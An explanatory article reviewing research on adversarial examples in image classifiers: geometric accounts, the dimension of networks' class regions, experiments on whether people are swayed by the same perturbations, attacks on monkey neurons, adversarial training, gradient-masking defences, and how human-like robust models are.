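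Another geometric explanation is that the training pictures hardly vary in some directions, so they do little to determine how a network's answer should change in those directions. The network's decision boundary can therefore tilt and pass very close to the pictures without causing any training errors. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) develops this idea as an alternative to the linear explanation. The idea resembles what Ord calls hyperpolation. Ilyas and colleagues object that tilting amounts to overfitting, and that a new network should not have learned anything about ordinary photographs from adversarial changes caused by overfitting.

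### How many pictures does a network call a cat?

The geometric theorems concern the space of pictures or the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at everything that a network puts in a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible inputs to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

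{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

The set of images a model labels "cat" includes cat photographs, but it can also include any other combination of 3,072 colour values, even one that looks like static. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this set extends in nearly every direction of image space. A picture of a dog would then always be close to an image that the model confidently labels "cat".

The set is far too large to list, so they sample it. Each sample starts as random noise, and a program follows the gradient to raise the network's confidence in the class until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

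PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of colour values, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along different directions is uncorrelated. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, the participation ratio is 20. If one direction has a variance of 9, another has a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because the first direction accounts for 90% of the variance.

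For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

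To connect dimension with distance, they use a toy model in which the class is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term is there because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and the ellipsoid can't reduce that difference in a direction in which it has no extent. The second term is the distance left over when the ellipsoid is too short to reach the picture in the directions it does have.

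For pictures with 3,072 colour values, the squared distance to an ellipsoid of only a few dimensions is about 500, close to the 512 between two random pictures. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 50, although the formula gives about 11 for the axes they chose. A budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most about 3, so the toy model shows why more dimensions bring the class closer but doesn't explain why such small changes are enough.

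They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions, and those classes should lie farther from a random picture. Both predictions held, even though nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional classes. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network, with 0% robust accuracy, to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise rose from nearly zero to about 600.

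In a few cases, the search turned static into images people could recognise. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, and its participation ratios for those classes were 80, 133 and 140. Samples from classes with much higher ratios looked like noise.

### Is the comparison with photographs fair?

Natural photographs poorly represent the full range of pictures that people would call a cat, because people also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and behind heavy speckle. People still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel, so the full set of pictures they see as cats must also extend in all 3,072 directions. The human set therefore has the same number of dimensions as the network's set.

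The participation ratio is less sensitive to this problem because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose a set of cat photographs has a participation ratio of 10 and its colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Adding visible but harmless speckle with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the ratio only to about 13. Drawings and negatives would presumably raise it further, but probably not close to 3,060.

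The way the researchers sample the network's set is a bigger problem. The search starts from random noise, which already has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a standard network confident, so its samples are still almost entirely the noise they started from. If the search had started from photographs of dogs, the samples would have looked like dogs and had a much lower participation ratio. The figure of 3,060 therefore depends on the starting points as well as the set.

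The measurement does show that almost any patch of static is a very short distance from a picture that the network confidently classifies as a cat. People do not see cats in most of these pictures. Nguyen and colleagues' earlier work on fooling images showed that such pictures exist, but not how densely they fill the space. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search starting from photographs. The distances were slightly shorter than from static, and the two were closely correlated across networks, so the result about distance also holds for photographs.

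The results for CLIP are harder to interpret. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.6 between picture and caption, but a real photograph with a simple caption typically scores about 0.3. Their set for "a photo of a cat" therefore excludes most photographs of cats. In a separate test on larger pictures, the set for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had about as many dimensions as the set for a caption of random letters.

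### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

Robustness could be the cause of the low-dimensional samples in the 18 networks. A robust network's answers change slowly as the picture changes, so the search has to move farther from the starting noise before the network becomes confident. On the way, the search replaces more of the noise with patterns that the samples share, which lowers the participation ratio. Adversarial training could also cause both the robustness and the low dimension. The pattern across the networks therefore doesn't show that lowering the dimension of a class makes a network robust.

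The link between dimension and distance is also partly a result of the method, because both measurements come from the same search. When the search ends close to its starting noise, the distance is short and the participation ratio is high.

One network doesn't fit well with the idea that dimension alone determines robustness. Its robust accuracy is 43%, yet its participation ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Researchers could settle the matter by training networks to have low-dimensional classes without showing them any attacks, then measuring their robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they studied only existing networks.

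### What each explanation implies about the rule

The explanations are largely compatible. Fragile patterns may determine the direction of a network's weights, while the linear arithmetic explains how thousands of tiny changes along those weights add up. A network that responds to such patterns anywhere in image space would also classify much static as a cat, as Salvatore and colleagues found. But they object that reliance on particular fragile features would not explain why the whole set of inputs that a network classifies confidently is smaller in robust networks.

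The accounts predict different effects from making a network robust. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, errors can move farther from typical points only if the classifier makes fewer of them. If networks use fragile patterns that actually predict the class, they should lose some accuracy when made to ignore those patterns. Results on CIFAR-10 support the second prediction. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 70.9% for changes of length 0.5, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. The network made about twice as many ordinary errors as it became more robust, so the limit on the spheres can't explain why the standard network was vulnerable.

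The linear account predicts that less linear networks are harder to fool, but according to Ilyas and colleagues, they are not. The account correctly predicts that attacks need less change per pixel at higher resolutions, but the geometric theorems predict this too, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A linear classifier could in principle use the same cues as people, so linearity alone doesn't show whether a model's rule resembles ours. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem would apply to any observer who makes a few mistakes, so it doesn't imply a different rule either. Adversarial examples that are bugs suggest that a network has learned roughly the right rule with scattered errors, and Nakkiran's non-transferable examples fit this description. The dimension results show that a network's categories extend far beyond ours, but most of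 the additional pictures in them are static, and a network could behave strangely on static while still using human cues on photographs.

Useful but fragile features are the strongest evidence that networks follow a different rule from people. The networks in the mislabelling experiment learned from pictures from which people would have learned nothing or the wrong thing, and what they learned helped them classify photographs they had never seen. They generalised successfully in a way that people do not appear to. If many of the patterns turn out to be whiskers and noses, however, networks may differ from people more in how much weight they give to small details than in which details they use.

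## Are people swayed by the images that fool machines?

Adversarial examples are evidence of a difference between people and machines only if people resist them, and until 2018 researchers largely assumed that people do. The usual definition makes this assumption hard to test, because it requires an adversarial example to leave a person's answer unchanged, which rules out any example that fools people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore required only that the observer make a mistake. They took the correct answer to be the label people had given the original photograph, and kept the changes small enough that someone with plenty of time would still give that label.

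### Cat or dog in a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer, the tendency of images that fool some models to fool others too. They altered photographs to fool ten CNNs at once, and added a layer to the networks that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a 255-point scale, which people can see on a screen but which leaves the object recognisable.

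The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns that cut short the brain's processing of it. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with what the photograph shows. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped pattern fooled them on 57% to 89%.

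People made more errors on the adversarial pictures than on the control pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might have to label an airplane altered towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to see. This bias was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

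Veerabadran and colleagues accept that part of the original rise in errors may come from hidden details. A change of 32 steps that lines up with a cat's face can cover the details that distinguish it from a dog's, while the control, the same change turned upside down, covers something else. When the researchers gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for the control.

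### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three online experiments with smaller changes, altering each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Participants could not choose based on the obvious content of the picture, perhaps an omelette, because it was the same in both versions.

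| What differed between the two versions | Participants | Choices of the targeted version beyond 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with the same changes mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across all four budgets and several target categories. Each design has a weakness. Making a cat more cat-like to a network might just sharpen the photograph. The mirrored changes may be less noticeable than the original ones, and people might choose the more distorted picture. The last design deals with both problems. People saw the same pair of pictures whether the question was about cats or trucks, and their choices depended on the question, which a general preference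 for sharp or distorted pictures would not explain. However, people may have interpreted such a strange question in different ways.

Even the smallest budget, which let each colour value move by at most 2 steps, had a reliable effect on people. In the cat-or-truck design, they chose the targeted version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that the alteration determined some choices and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

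People respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks. This weakens the strongest reading of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, that networks rely on patterns people cannot detect. Pictures that more strongly swayed the network not used to make them also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29). When 396 people chose between pictures altered with transformers and pictures altered with CNNs, they more often judged the transformer versions closer to the target. The transformers' changes followed edges more, which fits people's reliance on shape.

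People made few errors when asked to name what was in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps, so the pictures did not fool them in the ordinary sense. The comparison task detects a slight leaning that normally has no effect on the answer, because the actual object, such as an omelette, is easy to recognize.

Being swayed by a change is also different from noticing it. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected over 30,000 ratings of pictures from "unrestricted" attacks, which do not have to keep the change to each pixel within a small limit. People could easily tell these pictures from authentic ones, although the attacks' inventors had called them imperceptible. This is a reason to doubt claims of invisibility based only on calculation, but it does not show which object people saw.

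### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Five of the eight experiments used Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surfaces. They recruited 1,800 people in all, and each picture stayed on screen until the participant answered.

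In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a label from another picture in the set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. In a version with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants still did better than chance. The proportion was similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" instead of having people guess the network's label.

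These percentages count people who scored above chance, which is low when there are 48 labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that someone who matched the network on 2 pictures out of 48 counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted too. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data to calculate how often the average participant gave the network's answer.

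| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or another | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
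| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels chose the network's label for even half the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one labeled "chainlink fence" that does resemble a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating implausible options. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. If the alternatives are a penguin and a bagel, volcano is an easy guess. In a new experiment, 100 people labeled ten images, choosing each time between the network's label and three plausible alternatives. For the orange curve, the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, which can all look orange or glowing. People agreed with the network 28.5% of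 the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the same images with random alternatives, agreed 49.8% of the time.

The researchers picked the rival labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5%, like 49.8%, is not a neutral measure. But the network had the same rivals among its 1,000 possible labels and was still more than 99% confident. The orange curve was enough for the network to single out a volcano, while it only narrowed people's answers to a group of things that share a colour and a shape.

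The choice of image mattered as much. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues selected one fooling image that people found easy to match to its label and one that they found hard. People agreed with the network well above chance on the easy images and below chance on the hard ones. The researchers also made new images resembling static and asked people which of three best matched a label. People performed at chance, and they did not do reliably better on any single image. Using images that fooled ten networks at once did not increase agreement either. When the options included close alternatives, two networks gave such an image the same label over 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time.

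A weaker version of Zhou and Firestone's finding still holds. People can often see what prompted the network's answer when the options are very different, but they rarely arrive at that answer themselves. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this might exaggerate the difference between people and networks, because a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label from its list and cannot mark that distinction.

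These experiments provide less evidence about slight changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye or the monitor more than how people recognise objects. Those limits are probably part of the explanation for the smallest changes, but they cannot be all of it, because Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias at 2 steps, so some of the pattern does get past them. Dujmović and colleagues add that networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or viewing angle that people see clearly.

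### Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain

In all these experiments, people looked at images that researchers had made to fool networks. A direct attack on a network follows its gradient, which requires its weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. There may therefore be adversarial images for people that nobody knows how to find. If so, the usual contrast between fragile machines and robust people is unfair.

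Testing a network with images made to fool a different one can be misleading. In Nakkiran's experiments, changes tailored to one network almost never fooled a freshly trained one. A test using only those images would have made the new network look almost immune, although an attack using the new network's own gradient would have fooled it as easily as the first.

Trial and error is a poor substitute for the gradient when the subject is a person. A network returns its confidence to many decimal places, so an attacker can detect the effect of a tiny change with a single query. A person only presses a button, so an experimenter needs many answers to detect a small effect. Distinguishing a change that moves people's choices from 50% to 52% from one that does nothing takes at least 2,500 answers, which bring the standard error down to one percentage point, and a search has to compare many possible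 changes for every picture.

Theory also gives some reason to expect that people have adversarial images of their own. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem about spheres applies to any observer who makes a few mistakes, but it fits real pictures poorly. Veerabadran and colleagues make a similar point and add that people and networks need not be vulnerable to the same images.

Elsayed and colleagues leave open why their images stopped misleading people who had time to look. The brain has many feedback connections, which their CNNs lacked, and with enough time these may make people more robust. Or people may remain highly vulnerable, but to images that networks without feedback can't help researchers find.

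For a fairer comparison with people, networks can be tested on attacks that did not use their weights. The 85.3% in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment came from such a network, so the attackers had no more access to it than to the participants. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a similar comparison using a naming task. People saw an altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The changes had a total length of up to 30, or about 20 steps per colour value if spread evenly. Changes generated from a standard ResNet-50 badly disrupted a second ResNet-50 with different starting weights but had very little effect on people.

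The comparison isn't really equal, though. A second ResNet-50 is likely to have the same weak points as the first because it has the same design and training pictures, which a person doesn't share. These comparisons establish that networks have weaknesses in common that people mostly don't share. This supports the claim that networks and people generalise differently, but it doesn't show that people have no comparable weaknesses.

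Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by comparing people with one another. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they showed 60 people pictures designed to make two networks disagree, with no time limit. They also tested 17 other networks. On average, these networks matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures targeted neither the people nor the 17 networks, although these networks were again related to the two that the pictures did target.

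Critics also object that the effect on people is small. Dujmović and colleagues note that people's accuracy in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment fell by less than 10 percentage points, while networks misclassify such pictures with high confidence. This is a fair objection to the claim that people and networks see alike. It is a weaker answer to the problem of access, because the pictures were made to fool networks, and pictures made to fool people could have a much larger effect.

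People's answers stayed steady when they saw pictures altered using a standard network, but people are not immune to every change of that size. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes of the same size altered most people's answers when the changes came from networks trained to withstand attacks.

### Attacks aimed at a brain

Researchers have come closest to equal access by recording from a monkey. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) placed electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. They fitted a network to predict how 21 recording sites would respond to pictures, then used the network's gradient to alter photographs. They showed these to the monkey and fitted the network again with the new responses, repeating the process over six days.

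The attacks became more effective as the model improved. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes on the neurons grew 2.7-fold. These changes had a total length of 1, smaller than the change from turning a single black pixel white. With changes of length 10, photographs from the category a site normally responded to least could make it fire at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the category it normally responded to most.

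To compare neurons with units in a network, Guo and colleagues divided each one's largest change in response by how much its responses normally varied between photographs. By this measure, the recording sites in the monkey were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks trained to withstand attacks. The monkey figure is a lower bound on sensitivity, because the researchers attacked the recording sites through an imperfect model, whereas they had full access to the networks.

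This is the best evidence that biological vision has weaknesses nobody had noticed. But it comes from single recording sites, and Guo and colleagues tailored each change to one of them. A judgement draws on many neurons, and the others might outweigh the one targeted. The researchers did not test whether the monkey mistook one object for another.

One experiment suggests that knowing more about how a person judges images also makes it easier to create images that sway them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that lay between two categories for a network, such as 3 and 7. The 246 people whose data they kept often disagreed about what the digits were. In a follow-up, 18 people each judged about 500 of these digits, and the researchers adjusted a copy of the network to predict each person's answers. They then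 used pairs of these personal models to make digits that, for example, one person should read as a 3 and the other as a 7.

With the new digits, the two people in a pair split between the two intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than with the first batch. When they did split, each person gave the answer meant for them about 12 points more often. A few hundred answers were therefore enough to learn something useful about one person's category boundaries. But the digits were already ambiguous, and pushing someone towards one reading of an ambiguous digit is much easier than making them mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a dog. Testing whether people have adversarial examples in that stricter sense would require a loop like the one Guo and colleagues used on neurons, but targeting people's answers to slightly altered photographs.

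## Does training against attacks make a model judge as people do?

If standard networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that people ignore, training them to withstand attacks might also make them judge pictures more as people do. Some evidence supports this, including Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes made to pictures using attack-resistant networks alter people's answers. But withstanding small changes is a much narrower goal than putting every picture in the category a person would choose.

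### Training on the worst allowed change

Adversarial training alters each training picture to raise the network's error as far as the budget allows, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as one problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

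min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct class and J for the error. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that raises the error most for fixed weights. In the outer problem, the trainer finds the weights that minimize the average worst-case error. When ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

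Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers use a short attack instead. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random change and take ten steps of 2/255, following the sign of the gradient. After each step, they pull any colour value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Suppose a red value of 120 starts with no change and the gradient is positive. The value rises by 2 at each step until it reaches 128, then stays there unless the gradient changes sign. They then update the network's weights and attack the next pictures using the new weights. A training step with this attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

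### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of the ones that looked impressive failed when somebody attacked them competently. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives an example published at a leading computer security conference. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack on a subset of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, even though an attack is supposed to lower it. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

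A defence like this makes adversarial examples hard to find by following the gradient, but does not remove them. Attacks that rely on the gradient fail, so the inventors conclude that there are no adversarial examples. To catch such cases, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which searches at random without a gradient. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, three published defences with ordinary accuracies between 89% and 94% have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

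AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. One network on the list scored 71.3% against it, but only 64.2% once testers added adversarial examples made against the older network it was built from. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack could lower. Only a mathematical proof could show that no change within the budget fools the network.

### How robust are the best models?

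The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results from a vision transformer, including on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web.

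| Network | Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.0% | 95.8% |
| Top of RobustBench | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.1% | 82.5% |
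| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the others because its budget is half as large. It was well above the previous best of 59.6%, but reaching it took about 12 times as much computation. Adversarial training can also make a network more resistant to kinds of attack that the training did not include. When the limit applied to the total length of the change instead of to each pixel, this network's robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network.

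The best listed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 22 points between the 2018 network and one from October 2020, but by only about 8 points from then until 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and estimated that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network. The estimate extrapolates far beyond those runs, and a better training method could change it.

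### What robustness costs

The table hides how much ordinary accuracy the top CIFAR-10 networks lost by training against attacks, because it compares them with an older, smaller standard network that trained without the synthetic pictures. Next to that network, they seem to have lost little or no accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' transformer even beats it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust networks with existing results for their architectures after standard training. Where the architectures matched exactly, the robust networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. These averages include old and weak networks, but may still understate the loss of accuracy for recent ones, many of which had extra training pictures that the standard networks lacked.

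Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts a loss of this kind, but some of it may be avoidable. Wu and colleagues used a training method with a setting, β, that controls how heavily a network is penalised for answering differently on the original and altered pictures. When they raised β from 2 to 6 for one network, its ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 also fell, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

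Adversarial training also reduces accuracy in robot learning. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that standard training produced the most accurate networks, but these had no resistance to attacks. Larger networks lost less accuracy under adversarial training, so the researchers think that scale and better methods might eventually eliminate the loss.

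### When the attack fools people as well

As a network becomes more robust, the changes that still fool it begin to affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network at 8/255, and later the originals. They were right roughly 64% of the time on the altered pictures, about 25 points lower than on the originals.

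Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the researchers judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class, such as a horse. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. By contrast, nobody sees a gibbon in the picture of a panda that GoogLeNet called a gibbon.

It also means that 100% is the wrong target. If people would get all the remaining test pictures right, they would score about 90% on the full set, which is also where the fitted curves level off. Without the 727 pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%, so most of the gap remains. The three people were members of the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a change of 8 steps per colour value can hide a good deal. The attack targeted the network, so 90% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed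 at them.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) saw earlier signs of the same effect when they computed how a network's error changes with each pixel and displayed this gradient as an image. The image looks like noise for a standard network, but for an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object, so people can see what the network is responding to. This fits with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that searches on some robust networks turn static into recognisable animals.

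Gaziv and colleagues measured how image changes made with attack-trained networks affect people's answers. They used ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand changes with a total length of 3, or about 2 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. When they used these networks to make changes ten times as long, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

The researchers could also steer people towards a particular category. When they altered a picture towards a category such as "crab", people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine options. This worked about as well on photographs from social media (55%) and better on random noise (70%). Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, with the same limit on the total change, had no effect. It made little difference whether people saw the picture for 0.1 or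 0.8 seconds, so haste doesn't explain the result.

Changes still had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. Making a network more robust also did not bring it steadily closer to people. Training with a limit of 10 instead of 3 did not clearly improve the match, and changes made with the limit-10 network disrupted people's answers less than changes of the same size made with the limit-3 network.

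The steering experiments are good evidence that robust networks respond to many of the same things as people. But they only test whether changes that alter the network's answer also alter people's answers. A network could pass this test and still put the boundary between two categories in a different place than people do.

### Pictures on which two robust models disagree

Researchers can test where people draw the line between two categories with a controversial stimulus, an image built so that two models confidently put it in different categories. A person who chooses between those categories has to side with one of the models. According to Reznik and colleagues, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this with small pictures and found that people tended to side with an adversarially trained model over a standard one. When both models were robust, however, the images often didn't look like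 anything, so people's answers were weak evidence of where they would draw the line.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. They searched only among pictures that BigGAN could produce, so every image contained something like an object. The four models were robust ImageNet classifiers, two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their robust accuracies ranged from 42% to 62% at a budget of 4/255.

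For each image, the researchers picked two of the models and assigned each a different category from a list of eight, such as lion and race car. A program then varied the numbers that BigGAN turns into a picture, looking for the lowest value of

−ln p₁(lion) − ln p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the first and second model. If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the program can't do well by convincing only one model. With six pairs of models, 56 ways to assign the categories and the best three images from each combination, this produced 1,008 images.

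Sixty people each judged 168 of the images with no time limit, and every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the options came from two models.

| Who predicts a participant's choice | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images built against it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
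| The majority of other participants, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The same four models, on images built against other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all the images | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant, on all the images | 81.3% |

People's uncertainty does not explain the first row. When participants said they were certain, the four models predicted only 48% to 53% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted about 93%. The models did no better on images on which all ten people agreed.

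### Why half is not as bad as it sounds

A score near 50% does not imply that the models were guessing, because the four scores had to average 50%, and they do (50.0%). On every image, the two models gave opposite answers and the participant had to choose one, so each choice matched exactly one model. Every model also appeared in the same number of images.

The search also looked for images on which the models disagreed. Even if two models each agreed with people on 99% of ordinary photographs, a good enough search would still find pictures on which they differ, and people's judgments of those pictures would be divided between the two models' answers.

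The experiment could have produced scores far from 50%. If one model had judged as people do, it would have won most of the votes. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human choices from each model's own preferences. The model used to generate the choices scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, no model won significantly more votes than its rival in any of the six pairs. None of the four is therefore much more human-like than the others, but the experiment did not measure how often any of them would disagree with a person on an ordinary picture.

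The 17 further models give a fairer comparison because the search targeted neither them nor the participants. Reznik and colleagues chose them from RobustBench's highest-ranked ImageNet models, leaving out close relatives of the four used to build the images. The right human figure for comparison is 81.3%, the agreement between two individuals, because a majority vote smooths out personal quirks and so predicts better than a single person can. The models exceed the 50% expected from guessing by a little over half as much as another person does.

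Even this comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because several of the 17 are related to the targeted ones. The images are also deliberately strange, so the 14-point gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. This is weak evidence against the models sharing one non-human rule, which should have made them agree with each other more. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose these images because they divide robust models, which makes agreement among similar models less likely.

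### One property or two?

Reznik and colleagues found no relationship between the robustness of the 17 models and how often they agreed with people, although the models' robust accuracies ranged from 39% to 61% at 4/255. This suggests that robustness and human likeness are different properties. ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four original models, yet it agreed with people more often than Swin-L, the most robust, on images built against other models. Seventeen models with different training methods are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The experiment also included no standard network, so it can't show how much adversarial training had already helped.

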